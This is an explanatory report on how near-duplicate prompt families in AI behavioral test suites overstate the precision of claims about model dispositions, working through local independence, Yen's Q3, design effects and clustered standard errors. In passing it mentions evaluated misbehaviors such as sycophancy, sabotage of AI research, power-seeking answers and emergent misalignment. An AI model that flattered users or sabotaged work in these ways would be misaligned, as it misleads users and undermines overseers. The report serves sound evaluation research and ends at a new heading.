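# How Much Correlated Test Prompts Inflate Confidence About an AI System's Dispositions

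## Behavioral test suites and what they are used to conclude

A behavioral test suite is a set of prompts or scenarios whose scores researchers combine to support a claim about an AI model. These claims are more about conduct than skill, such as whether a model flatters its users, refuses dangerous requests, deceives people or resists shutdown. Developers run the suites before they release a model and publish the results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests" on sensitive topics. Anthropic wrote that hallucination and sycophancy (the habit of telling people what they want to hear) were "also markedly improved" in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5.

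Claims about an AI system's dispositions often rest on scores averaged over hundreds or thousands of prompts. Many of those prompts are variations on a few scenarios, and the result on the fifth variation may add little to the result on the first. When that happens, the number of prompts overstates the amount of evidence.

### From prompts to a claim

In the simplest design, researchers write or collect a list of prompts, send each one to the model, score the answers and average the scores. According to *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), evaluators running safety benchmarks usually collect one response per prompt, often at temperature zero (where the model always picks its most probable next word), and then pool the responses into a summary for each risk category.

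Newer tools automate most of the work. Anthropic released two of them, Petri and Bloom, as open-source software in late 2025. Petri explores many behaviors in simulated conversations, while Bloom measures how often one chosen behavior occurs. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, and integrated it with Bloom.

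*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-stage process that starts with a seed file, in which a researcher supplies a description of the behavior, any example transcripts and the settings. First, a model reads the seed and writes an account of what to look for. Second, it drafts scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the model under test. Third, a model plays the user and any software tools in conversation with the model under test. Fourth, a judge model reads each transcript and scores the behavior from 1 to 10. The headline figure, the elicitation rate, is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

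One of their benchmarks covers delusional sycophancy, in which a model encourages a user's fantastical beliefs, such as telepathy with a pet. They ran three suites of 100 conversations on each of 16 models. To check the judge, Claude Opus 4.1, they labeled 40 transcripts by hand, across a range of behaviors, and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between their scores and the judge's. Claude Opus 4.1 also devised the scenarios and played the user, so "This model is rarely sycophantic" means that Claude Opus 4.1 gave a score of 7 or higher to few of the conversations it had helped create.

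### Disposition, observed rate and capability

The short version nevertheless makes a larger claim, because it is about the model rather than those conversations. It attributes to the model a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of situations, including untested ones. The word comes from psychology. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use it in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* for the underlying tendencies that shape people's responses in social contexts, and extend it to the advice that language models give.

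Evaluators can know exactly how often a model shows a behavior on a fixed set of prompts and still know little about its disposition, since the rate depends on which prompts they chose. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns in the notes to its results that absolute scores depend on the proportion of scenarios that could plausibly bring out the behavior, which is "largely arbitrary". Results also depend on which model plays the user. Gupta and colleagues had four models act out the same set of scenarios. One test compared an ordinary model with a copy instructed to grow increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. The two differed by about 1 point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, and by about 6 when the other models did.

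A tendency that shows up in one kind of prompt may not show up in another. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked models to rate their own values and then gave them realistic dilemmas from users. Models that endorsed thinking before acting often recommended the impulsive option.

A capability, by contrast, is something a model can do when someone tries to elicit it. A model that declines to write a threatening letter can usually write one. Bloom's sabotage benchmark measures a capability, although it appears beside the others. The model is instructed to pursue a hidden harmful goal, and Gupta and colleagues state that they are testing its ability, not its motivation. A single clear success is strong evidence of a capability, but a disposition concerns how often a model does something and over what range of situations, so a claim about one depends much more on the number and variety of the prompts.

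### Variance, correlation and standard error

Suppose a model gives a sycophantic answer to 2 of 10 prompts. If sycophantic answers score 1 and the others score 0, the average score is 0.2. Variance measures how widely the scores spread around their average, and is calculated as the average squared distance from it. Eight scores lie 0.2 below the average and two lie 0.8 above it, so the variance is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

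The standard error measures how far the average would typically move if researchers drew a fresh set of prompts of the same kind. For independent results, it is the square root of the variance divided by the number of results, here √(0.16 / 10) ≈ 0.126. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the average. With ten prompts, that interval is too wide to be useful. The obvious remedy is to add more prompts, since four times as many halve the standard error.

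That remedy assumes the results are independent. Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two results go together, and at 0 one result doesn't help predict the other. Suppose the ten prompts form five pairs. If both prompts in a pair always get the same result, their correlation is 1 and the second adds nothing, so the standard error is that of five results, or √(0.16 / 5) ≈ 0.179. In general, the average of two results with variance σ² and correlation ρ has variance σ²(1 + ρ) / 2. With a correlation of 0.3, each pair's average has a variance of 0.104, and the standard error for the whole set is √(0.104 / 5) ≈ 0.144. The overall average is 0.2 whether the correlation is 0, 0.3 or 1, so it doesn't indicate how correlated the prompts are.

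Researchers can also estimate the spread by generating the suite more than once. Gupta and colleagues generate the entire suite three times and plot the standard deviation of the three elicitation rates. Their error bars therefore reflect much of the variation between suites, including differences in which scenarios happened to be generated. However, three repeats give only a rough estimate, and the method cannot detect an influence that the shared seed has on all three suites.

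### How near-copies enter a suite

Prompts made from the same scenario, template or seed form a prompt family, as do paraphrases of one another. Evaluators often create families on purpose, because a model's answer can change with small changes of wording. The current version of Bloom has this feature built in. The standard example in *Behaviors*, Meridian Labs' guide to Bloom's settings, has 5 base scenarios with 2 variations on each, for "15 total evaluations". One stock variation, "noise", changes an unimportant detail, such as the user's name or the name of a tool. The similarity between variations is useful for testing how stable a behavior is, but it becomes a problem when someone treats the 15 evaluations as 15 separate scenarios.

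In the original Bloom, a suite of 50 with the diversity setting at 0.2 consisted of ten distinct scenarios, each with four altered versions. Gupta and colleagues examined the scores within such groups of five. They found that nearly every version drew out the behavior in some groups and hardly any did in others. Scores in groups with middling averages were unstable and could be high or low.

Other families of similar prompts arise by accident. AdvBench is a collection of 520 harmful requests used to test whether models refuse. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), more than 45% of its prompts are near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures both how similar prompts are in wording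 and how similarly they rank a group of models. Many benchmarks overlap heavily on both measures, and each measure detects some redundancy that the other misses.

Repeated sampling is the extreme case of prompt variation, since every "variation" is the same prompt. Taubenfeld and colleagues generated 16 scenarios from each of 155 statements in psychological questionnaires, and 2,262 scenarios remained after human checks. They sampled 20 answers to each scenario from every model, or 45,240 answers per model. Even where human annotators split evenly between two courses of action, on average more than 91% of a model's answers to a scenario favored the same one. The 20 samples can estimate the model's rate on that scenario, as intended, but they contain no information about scenarios outside the test set. The documentation for Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* recommends repeated runs "to gain additional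 confidence in results", but by default the software averages the runs into one score per scenario, so the repeats do not increase the number of data points.

The number of data points can also grow at the scoring stage. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic ran 181 seed instructions, each outlining one scenario. Of these, 70 were new and the rest came from the earlier version, with revisions. Two models each acted out every seed, producing 362 transcripts per tested model. Three judges then scored every transcript, producing 1,086 scores, or six per seed. Anthropic plots the averages with 95% confidence intervals but does not state how the intervals treat scores that share a seed.

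An estimated 45% of the benchmarks in SafetyPrompts, a database of AI safety benchmarks, contain questions that a language model wrote. An early example is Anthropic's 2022 Advanced AI Risk dataset, which has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as the desire for power. People wrote roughly a third of the questions and models wrote the rest. Researchers who reviewed the dataset in 2024 found some identical questions ten or more times, which gives the response to each of those questions extra weight. They also found entries with no question, answer options with hints attached, and whole categories with the answer key reversed.

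The same check showed how much a common author can matter. In the category on power, a simple classifier could tell the human-written questions from the model-written ones with 99% accuracy. Averaged over the categories, the rate of worrying answers differed between the two sets by 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 points for Claude 3 Haiku. The widest gap was Haiku's on power-seeking, at 25% on human-written questions and 88% on model-written ones, though this was one of the categories with a reversed key, so part of that gap may be a scoring error. The researchers reduced the average gap to 2 or 3 points by generating new questions with a better model, but only after they matched the topics to those in the human-written set. Thousands of questions from one author can share a choice of topics that another author would not have made, and that choice affects the measured rate.

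### An invented suite

Real suites mix all of these sources of redundancy, which complicates the arithmetic, so this report uses a simpler, invented suite as its example. The suite tests for sycophancy with 1,000 prompts, divided into 40 families of 25. In one family, a user shows the model a weak poem and asks for an opinion. The 25 versions differ in the user's name, the subject of the poem and the phrasing of the request. In another family, a user insists on a wrong date for a historical event. Each answer scores 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if not.

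Any two results from the same family are assumed to have a correlation of 0.3, and results from different families are, for now, treated as unrelated. The 0.3 applies to a model whose disposition stays fixed. Across a group of models, results would also correlate because some models are more sycophantic than others, which is the pattern the suite is meant to find. The 0.3 is the correlation that remains after accounting for disposition. When no such correlation remains, psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental traits, call this local independence.

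Say 100 of the model's 1,000 answers are sycophantic. If the results were independent, the standard error would be √(0.09 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, and an evaluator would report a rate of 10% with a 95% confidence interval from about 8.1% to 11.9%. But if results within a family have a correlation of 0.3 and one version of the poem prompt draws a sycophantic answer, the chance that another version does too is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 37%, compared with 10% for a prompt from any other family.

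### The argument

The case against taking the narrow interval at face value has three premises:

1. Results within a suite are correlated beyond what the model's disposition explains.
2. The confidence that evaluators state, or that readers form from the number of prompts, treats the results as independent.
3. Treating such results as independent overstates how precisely the suite measures the disposition.

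Therefore, confidence in claims about the dispositions of AI models is inflated.

The argument's premises need different kinds of support. Experiments on models can show whether results are correlated and how strongly. Evidence about how evaluators arrive at their stated confidence has to come from their actual practice, which can vary from one system card to the next. The effect of correlation on precision is mathematical, but it depends on the correlation's sign and size and on whether the evaluator means to generalize to the same prompts again, new prompts of the same kind, or situations unlike any in the suite. The conclusion concerns only the evaluator's confidence in a claim, so the argument could be sound even if a model is as rarely sycophantic as its developer reports.

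## When two prompts count as separate evidence

The argument's first premise concerns correlation that a model's disposition does not explain. Psychometricians met the same problem in exams, where several questions often refer to one reading passage. They call what a test measures a latent trait, an unobserved quantity that they infer from many scored responses using a measurement model. A language model's level of sycophancy can be such a trait. Two prompts then count as separate evidence if, among models with the same level of the trait, the result on one prompt does not help predict the result on the other.

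### Local independence

Let θ stand for the trait and X₁, …, Xₙ for the results on n prompts. Local independence holds if, for every possible pattern of results x₁, …, xₙ,

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ | θ) = P(X₁ = x₁ | θ) × … × P(Xₙ = xₙ | θ).

The probability of the whole pattern of results, given the trait, is the product of the probabilities of the individual results. Edwards, Houts and Cai (2017) express the same condition by saying that the trait is the only thing that makes the results vary together.

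The words "given the trait" matter because results on a good test should correlate across test-takers. A student who gets one question right is more likely to get the next one right, as Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017) note in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*. Suppose that half of all language models give sycophantic answers to 10% of prompts and the other half to 50%, and that two prompts are locally independent. Then 1% of the less sycophantic models and 25% of the more sycophantic ones give sycophantic answers to both prompts, which is 13% of all models. If the two results were unrelated across models, the figure would be only 9%, because the overall rate on each prompt is 30%. The correlation across models is about 0.19, and all of it comes from the trait the evaluator wants to measure.

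If models with a rate of 10% were given two versions of the weak-poem prompt from the invented suite, 1% of them would flatter the user both times under local independence. With the 37% chance of a repeat calculated earlier, 3.7% would. The trait is the same for all these models, so it cannot explain the excess.

### Three pairs of prompts

Paraphrases violate local independence most clearly. If two prompts contain the same poem and differ only in the user's name, a model's answer to one helps an evaluator predict its answer to the other, even if the evaluator already knows exactly how sycophantic the model is.

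Two prompts can count as separate evidence when they present the same temptation in unrelated settings. For example, one user might want praise for a weak poem and another for an unsound business plan. Across models, the results may correlate as strongly as those of two paraphrases. But if the two prompts have only sycophancy in common, the correlation disappears among equally sycophantic models, and each prompt adds its own evidence.

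Whether two prompts are redundant depends on how broadly the evaluator defines the trait, so the evaluator has to define it first. Some models may be unusually ready to praise people's work but no more willing than others to accept a wrong date. The prompts about the poem and the business plan could then be locally independent given a tendency to overpraise, but locally dependent given sycophancy in general.

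Two prompts can also share only an answer format. If option A agrees with the user in a multiple-choice question about tax policy and in another about vitamins, a model that favors option A will look sycophantic on both. More generally, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Cartography* that if an unmodeled characteristic has variance σ² across models and affects the two responses with strengths b₁ and b₂, it adds b₁b₂σ² to their covariance (the unscaled form of correlation). When the characteristic is a preference for option A, and the agreeing answer is A in one question and B in the other, b₁ and b₂ have opposite signs and the added covariance is negative. The questions are locally dependent either way, although no check for similar wording or topics would pair them.

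### Surface and underlying dependence

*Local Dependence Indexes for Item Pairs Using Item Response Theory* (Chen and Thissen, 1997) distinguishes underlying dependence from surface dependence. Underlying dependence arises when a group of questions involves an additional trait that the rest of the test does not. Surface dependence arises when questions are so similar in content or position that people answer them alike. *A Graphical Diagnostic Classification Model* (Kang, Liu and Ying, 2017) gives the example of several questions, phrased slightly differently, that function as a single question. In the extreme case, the later answer repeats the earlier one, whatever the test-taker's level of the trait.

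The poem family could show either kind. A model might be especially prone to praising amateur poetry, which would be an additional trait, or it might give matching answers because a new name barely changes the input. An evaluator can count near-copies as one prompt, but a family that involves an additional trait also provides information about that narrower trait, which the evaluator may want to estimate separately.

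Some causes of dependence in human tests don't apply to language models. Balázs and De Boeck, in *Detecting local item dependence stemming from minor dimensions*, repeat psychometrician Wendy Yen's 1993 list of causes, which includes fatigue, practice, shared passages, response formats, raters and questions that ask for an explanation of the previous answer. Language models do not tire or improve with practice during a test, as Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. If an evaluator also sends each prompt in a fresh conversation, one answer cannot influence the next, but shared passages, formats and raters can still cause dependence.

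### Yen's Q3

Yen introduced Q3, one of the most widely used checks for local dependence, in 1984. To apply it to a suite, an evaluator needs results from many language models on the same prompts.

1. Fit a measurement model. The simplest is the Rasch model, which gives each language model a trait level θ and each prompt a difficulty β. The predicted probability of a sycophantic answer is exp(θ − β) / (1 + exp(θ − β)).
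2. Calculate the residuals. Each one is the actual result, 0 or 1, minus the predicted probability.
3. For each pair of prompts, correlate the residuals across the language models. This correlation is the pair's Q3.
4. Subtract the average Q3 of all pairs, and flag any pair that still exceeds a threshold.

Suppose two versions of the poem prompt both have a difficulty of 0.4. A model with a trait level of −1 has a predicted probability of about 0.2 of flattering the user on each. If it flatters the user both times, its residual is 0.8 on each prompt. A model with a trait level of 0.8 has a predicted probability of about 0.6, so if it gives honest criticism both times, its residual is −0.6 on each. Q3 is high when, for many models, a model's results depart from the predictions in the same direction on both prompts.

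The adjustment for the average corrects a negative bias in Q3. The evaluator has to estimate a model's trait level from the same results used to calculate the residuals. In the Rasch model, the usual estimate is the level at which the predicted number of sycophantic answers equals the actual number, so each model's residuals sum to zero. Positive residuals on some questions must therefore be offset by negative residuals on others, which pulls the average Q3 slightly below zero even when local independence holds. Yen suggested adding 1/(L − 1) to Q3 for a test of L questions, according to *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items* in the manual for Winsteps, a Rasch analysis program. That correction is 0.125 for nine questions and about 0.001 for 1,000 prompts.

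No single Q3 threshold suits every test. Christensen and colleagues found published studies with cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7, often without justification. They simulated tests with no local dependence, using 10 to 20 questions and 200 to 1,000 people, and recorded how large the highest Q3 became by chance. The critical values rose with the number of questions and fell with the number of people, but they were more stable when measured from the average Q3. Within the range tested, a Q3 more than 0.2 above the average suggested local dependence, and one more than 0.3 above it was unlikely between independent questions. For real data, they recommend simulating a threshold to match the test.

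Teachers rated the hyperactivity of 566 Danish schoolchildren on a nine-item scale. The items "blurts out answers" and "difficulty awaiting turn" had a Q3 (residual correlation) of 0.34. This was 0.46 above the average for all pairs, −0.12, which was close to the −0.125 that Yen's formula implies. In 10,000 simulated data sets without local dependence, the highest Q3 exceeded the average by more than 0.31 only 1% of the time.

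### Q3 in language-model benchmarks

Li and colleagues calculated Q3 for five benchmarks, with between 3,467 and 4,680 language models as test-takers. Their measurement model is more flexible than Rasch's because it also allows for lucky guesses and for differences in how sharply questions separate strong language models from weak ones. Four of the benchmarks test mathematics, science or common sense. The fifth, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods and is the closest to a test of disposition.

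| Benchmark | Average Q3 | Pairs above 0.20 (adjusted) | Pairs above 0.30 (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.004 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.011 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| ARC | 0.011 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| WinoGrande | 0.007 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds "reasonably well at the benchmark level", and suggest that the exceptions probably come from shared templates or overlapping topics. Local independence can hold much less well in tests for people. In *Towards standardized patient reported physical function outcome reporting*, which links ten questionnaires about physical abilities such as walking and climbing stairs, 10% of item pairs had a Q3 beyond ±0.25.

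Less reassuringly, *AI Cartography* found that some pairs of questions remained correlated in ways that none of the six ability structures it tested could explain. Hardy and colleagues analyzed more than 4,000 models on six other benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They repeatedly drew a small sample of questions from each benchmark and fitted the six structures, which ranged from a single general ability to a general ability plus correlated abilities for each benchmark. For each pair of questions, they then tested whether letting the residuals correlate would improve the fit.

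Their fit statistics are mixed. One index, the typical gap between the observed correlations and those a structure predicts, had medians from 0.10 to 0.22, above the usual limit of 0.08 for a good fit. By another index, which allows for the structure's complexity, five of the six met the usual standard. Hardy and colleagues also caution that a coupling shows only that the structure is wrong about that pair of questions, not that the two repeat each other. The structures most overestimated how related questions were between a test of following instructions and a test of multi-step reasoning.

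The two sets of results are compatible. Li and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately, whereas Hardy and colleagues also had to account for relationships between benchmarks. They also worked on different scales. Hardy and colleagues estimated correlations between continuous tendencies assumed to lie behind the right and wrong answers, which are usually larger than correlations between the answers themselves. Li and colleagues had also already dropped questions that barely correlated with the total score, which probably removed some that mainly reflected something other than what that score measures.

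The biggest difference is between counting the pairs that exceed 0.20 and testing whether any dependence is left. Balázs and De Boeck give a formula in which chance alone produces Q3 values with a standard deviation of about 1/√(N − 3), where N is the number of test-takers. That is 0.042 for the 566 schoolchildren and 0.017 for the 3,467 models in the HellaSwag analysis. In the HellaSwag analysis, a Q3 of 0.10 would be about six standard deviations from zero but still below the threshold. The true chance variation is somewhat larger because many models on such leaderboards are modified copies of one another. Even so, the 0.20 rule comes from much smaller samples and can miss a great deal of real dependence.

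### Small correlations in a large suite

Whether the remaining dependence matters depends on the number of prompts as well as the size of the correlations. If n results have variance σ² and the average correlation over all pairs is r, their average has variance

σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

With n = 2, this is the earlier formula for a pair of prompts. As n grows, the correlation is multiplied by a larger number.

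The invented suite has 499,500 pairs of prompts, of which 12,000, or 2.4%, are within a family. If those pairs have a correlation of 0.3 and all the others have none, the average correlation is only 0.0072. But the variance of the suite's average result is 1 + 999 × 0.0072, or about 8.2, times what it would be with independent results. An evaluator who ran Q3 on this suite, with enough models, would see an average correlation near zero and about 2.4% of pairs above 0.20. TruthfulQA's figures are similar, so they cannot rule out a similar problem. They do not prove there is one either, since negative correlations elsewhere could offset the positive ones.

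A language test with families of the same size shows the practical effect. Baghaei (2008), in *Local Dependency and Rasch Measures*, analyzed the answers of 160 people who had filled in 25 gaps in each of four passages. The ability estimates spanned 5.3 units on the Rasch scale when he treated the gaps as 100 separate questions, but 4.5 when he treated each passage as one question with many possible scores. Four people reached a hypothetical pass mark in the first analysis but not in the second.

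Local dependence does not distort every estimate, however. The researchers who linked the physical-function questionnaires removed the items that Q3 had flagged most often and refitted their measurement model. The new estimates for the remaining items correlated with the old ones at above 0.99. This is good evidence that the dependence had not distorted the items' estimated difficulties, but it is little evidence about the precision of anyone's score, because the true margin of error can be wider than the stated one even when the estimates barely change.

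### When the fitted trait absorbs the dependence

An average Q3 near zero is weak evidence of local independence, because the fitting procedure tends to produce one. In the Rasch model, each language model's residuals sum to zero however strongly the prompts depend on each other. In Li and colleagues' more flexible model, the estimate balances a weighted sum of the residuals instead, which has a similar effect. In the invented suite, fitting the trait would shift the average correlation from 0.0072 to about −0.001. The within-family pairs would still stand out, with correlations of about 0.29, because each family is too small a part of the suite to have much influence on the estimated trait.

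Q3 can miss an influence that all the prompts share. Suppose an evaluator rewrote the whole suite as multiple-choice questions and always listed the sycophantic answer first. A model that tends to choose the first option would score high throughout. The measurement model would assign it a high trait level and predict its results well, so the residuals would look normal. But the fitted trait would be a mixture of sycophancy and a preference for first options. Baghaei makes a similar point about human tests, where substantial local dependence makes it hard to say what the main dimension is.

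*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) refines Q3 by leaving both grading criteria in each pair out of the trait estimate, so their own results cannot influence the prediction. It sets the threshold using simulated data in which local independence holds exactly. These changes make Q3 better at finding a redundant pair, but they would not help with the rewritten suite, where the same preference for first options would still affect the estimate through the other 998 prompts.

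An evaluator could detect a model's habit of favoring answers in a certain position by listing the sycophantic answer last in only half of the prompts. The habit would then raise the model's score in one half and lower it in the other. The residuals would correlate positively within each half and negatively between the halves, and Q3 could detect that pattern. This method works only for influences the evaluator has thought to vary.

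## How many independent prompts a correlated suite is worth

Survey statisticians have long dealt with redundant results. Interviewing 25 households on each of 40 streets costs less than interviewing 1,000 households scattered across a country, but the average is less precise because neighbors tend to resemble one another. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish published a measure of how much precision such a design loses. The same measure converts a number of correlated prompts into the equivalent number of independent ones.

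### The design effect

Take one family of m prompts. Each result has variance σ², and any two results have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρσ². The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. There are m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, because each pair appears in both orders:

Var(sum) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ².

The family's average is its sum divided by m, which divides the variance by m² and gives the earlier formula for correlated results, applied to one family:

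Var(family average) = (σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If a suite has K families of this size and results from different families are unrelated, the variance of the suite's average is the variance for one family divided by K, or (σ² / Km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The first part is the variance that Km independent results would give. The part in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, so the standard error grows by its square root. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a design effect of 1.5 makes a confidence interval about 22.5% wider.

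The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent results that would give an equally precise average. In the invented suite, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2, which matches the figure from averaging the correlation over all 499,500 pairs. The 1,000 prompts are therefore worth about 122 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.0095 to 0.027, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate of sycophancy widens from 8.1%–11.9% to about 4.7%–15.3%. The estimate is still 10%, but an evaluator who needed to show that the rate was below 15% could no longer do so.

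### A ceiling on paraphrases

The correlation ρ is also the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in results that lies between families. In the invented suite, the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Of this, 30%, or 0.027, lies between families and 0.063 lies within them. The families' sycophancy rates therefore average 0.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. Since no rate can fall below zero, a spread this wide means that most families rarely draw out sycophancy and a few do so often.

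The two kinds of variance shrink at different speeds:

Var(suite average) = 0.027 / 40 + 0.063 / 1,000 = 0.000675 + 0.000063.

More than 90% of the remaining uncertainty comes from which 40 families of prompts the evaluator happened to write. Adding paraphrases reduces only the rest, so the effective sample size can never exceed K / ρ, or about 133, where K is the number of families and ρ is the correlation between prompts in the same family.

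| Versions per family | Total prompts | Design effect | Effective prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.0 | 40 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.2 | 91 | 0.031 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 8.2 | 122 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 30.7 | 130 | 0.026 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 133 | 0.026 |

Expanding each family from 25 versions to 100 would take 3,000 more prompts and add about 8 effective prompts, while writing 40 new families of 25 would take 1,000 more and add 122 effective prompts.

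The choice of families counts as a source of error only because the evaluator wants to generalize beyond them. If the evaluator cared only about these 40 scenarios, the first term would disappear and the standard error would be about 0.008. But a claim about a disposition also covers other scenarios, so the standard error must include the first term.

### Clustered standard errors

Real families differ in size and in how strongly their results correlate, so a single value of m and ρ may not describe them well. Social scientists handle this with clustered standard errors, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended the technique for AI evaluations. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, the groups are what the benchmark's authors sampled.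 Apart from a negligible correction, the calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the overall average from every score.
2. Add up the differences within each family.
3. Square each family's total and add the squares together.
4. Divide by the square of the number of prompts, and take the square root.

Positive and negative differences within a family largely cancel out before the family's total is squared if the results are independent, but they add up if the results agree. Suppose the invented suite's 100 sycophantic answers all came from four families, with 25 in each. Those four families would have totals of 25 × 0.9 = 22.5, and the other 36 would have totals of −2.5. The squares sum to 2,250, so the standard error is √(2,250 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.047, exactly the same as for 40 independent results. With a correlation of 0.3, a family's number of sycophantic answers typically differs from the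 expected 2.5 by about 4.3, compared with 1.5 under independence.

The method assumes only that results from different families are independent and that there are enough families. The evaluator doesn't need to supply a value for ρ or assume that families are alike.

Miller compared clustered and naive standard errors using Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, which has three or four questions per passage. It was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. MGSM most resembles the invented suite because each of its families contains versions of one problem. Its ratio implies a design effect of about 3.5 and an intraclass correlation of about 0.28.

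The three benchmarks show that a correlation near 0.3 is realistic for rewordings of a single question. But they all measure skill, so we can't tell from them how strongly results correlate in a test of disposition.

### Families of unequal size

When families differ in size, the correct m in the design-effect formula is the average size of the family that a randomly chosen prompt belongs to. A common shortcut is to use the average family size instead. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* calls this a reasonable approximation, which it is when the sizes are similar. But if half of the invented suite's families had 5 prompts and half had 45, the average family size would still be 25, while the correct m would be 41 because 900 of the 1,000 prompts would be in large families. The true design effect would be 13 and the effective sample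 size only 77. In a real collection of 946 documents analyzed in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the average document had about 15 sentences, but the average sentence came from a document with about 26.

A hierarchical model deals with unequal families more directly. In this model, each family's results vary around that family's underlying rate, and these rates vary around an overall rate. The evaluator estimates the family rates and the overall rate together. In the simplest version, with the variances of the invented suite, a family with 2 sycophantic answers out of 5 gets an estimated rate of about 30%, while a family with 18 out of 45 gets about 39%. Both had an observed rate of 40%, but five results are weaker evidence than 45 that a family is unusual, so the model moves the smaller family's estimate further toward the overall rate of 10%.

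The model also changes how much weight each family should get. In a simple average over prompts, a family of 45 prompts has nine times the weight of a family of 5, but it is worth only about 3.2 independent results, compared with 2.3 for the smaller family. Weighting each family by the number of independent results it is worth raises the uneven suite's effective sample size from 77 to about 109.

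Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute developed *HiBayES*, a framework for fitting statistical models of this kind to AI evaluations. It is Bayesian, so the evaluator starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and uses the data to narrow it. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared such statistical models with simpler methods on question-answering benchmarks and a benchmark for AI agents. Methods that ignored the grouping produced biased estimates of performance, which could make AI models look significantly different when they were not.

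The same comparison included the cluster bootstrap, in which the evaluator repeatedly draws whole groups at random, with replacement, and records how much the average changes. Its estimates accounted for the grouping but shifted substantially with the data regime. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the data regime. This is a reason to prefer hierarchical models when data are sparse, although their results then depend more on the starting assumptions.

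### Measured cases

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, calculated the effective sample size of a sycophancy test. Keough gave 350 prompts to eight versions of Google's Gemini under three sets of instructions, one of which told the model not to agree with false premises. A judge model scored the 8,830 responses from 1 to 5. Responses to the same prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.171. With about 25 responses per prompt, that gives a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716. Keough's main analysis treated all 8,830 responses as independent, so its confidence intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3. The finding that sycophancy differed between generations of Gemini also held in a second test that compared the generations prompt by prompt.

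The correlation of 0.171 was calculated from responses by different models under different instructions. Those differences add to the variance within each prompt, which lowers the correlation, so the figure should not be applied to a single model. A claim about one model under one set of instructions would rest on little more than one response per prompt, or roughly 350 in total, and its precision would depend on how similar the prompts were to each other.

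Correlations can be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether models can recommend repairs for industrial equipment, with an average of about 45 questions generated from each maintenance rule. Across 30 models, the correlation within a rule averaged 0.896. The design effect was about 40, so the benchmark was worth only 127 to 133 independent questions. For a model that scored 75%, accounting for the correlation raised the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

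Some suites repeat a handful of questions hundreds of times. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied why a model trained on bad advice about one topic starts to misbehave on others. Nadaf treats a question, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit:

| Set of answers | Answers | Distinct units | Answers per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early effects of training | 5,200 | 8 | 650 |
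| Interventions to prevent or cause misbehavior | 2,100 | 83 | 25 |
| Training on several topics | 670 | 52 | 13 |

The number of units equals the effective sample size only if answers within a unit always agree. If the correlation within units were 0.3, the 5,200 answers would be worth about 27 independent ones, which is more than the 8 units but still a tiny fraction of the answers collected.

In the intervention experiments, Nadaf found that one fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. If the 2,100 answers had been independent, the interval would have been only about 25.8% to 29.6%. Each of three training runs supplied 50 answers to each of 8 standard questions but only 4 to each of the others. The 27.7% figure weights every question equally. Weighting every answer equally gives 23.0%, because the 8 standard questions then have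 more than half the weight. Families of unequal size can therefore change the estimate as well as its margin of error, and the evaluator has to decide which average the claim is about.

### Repeated ratings by one model

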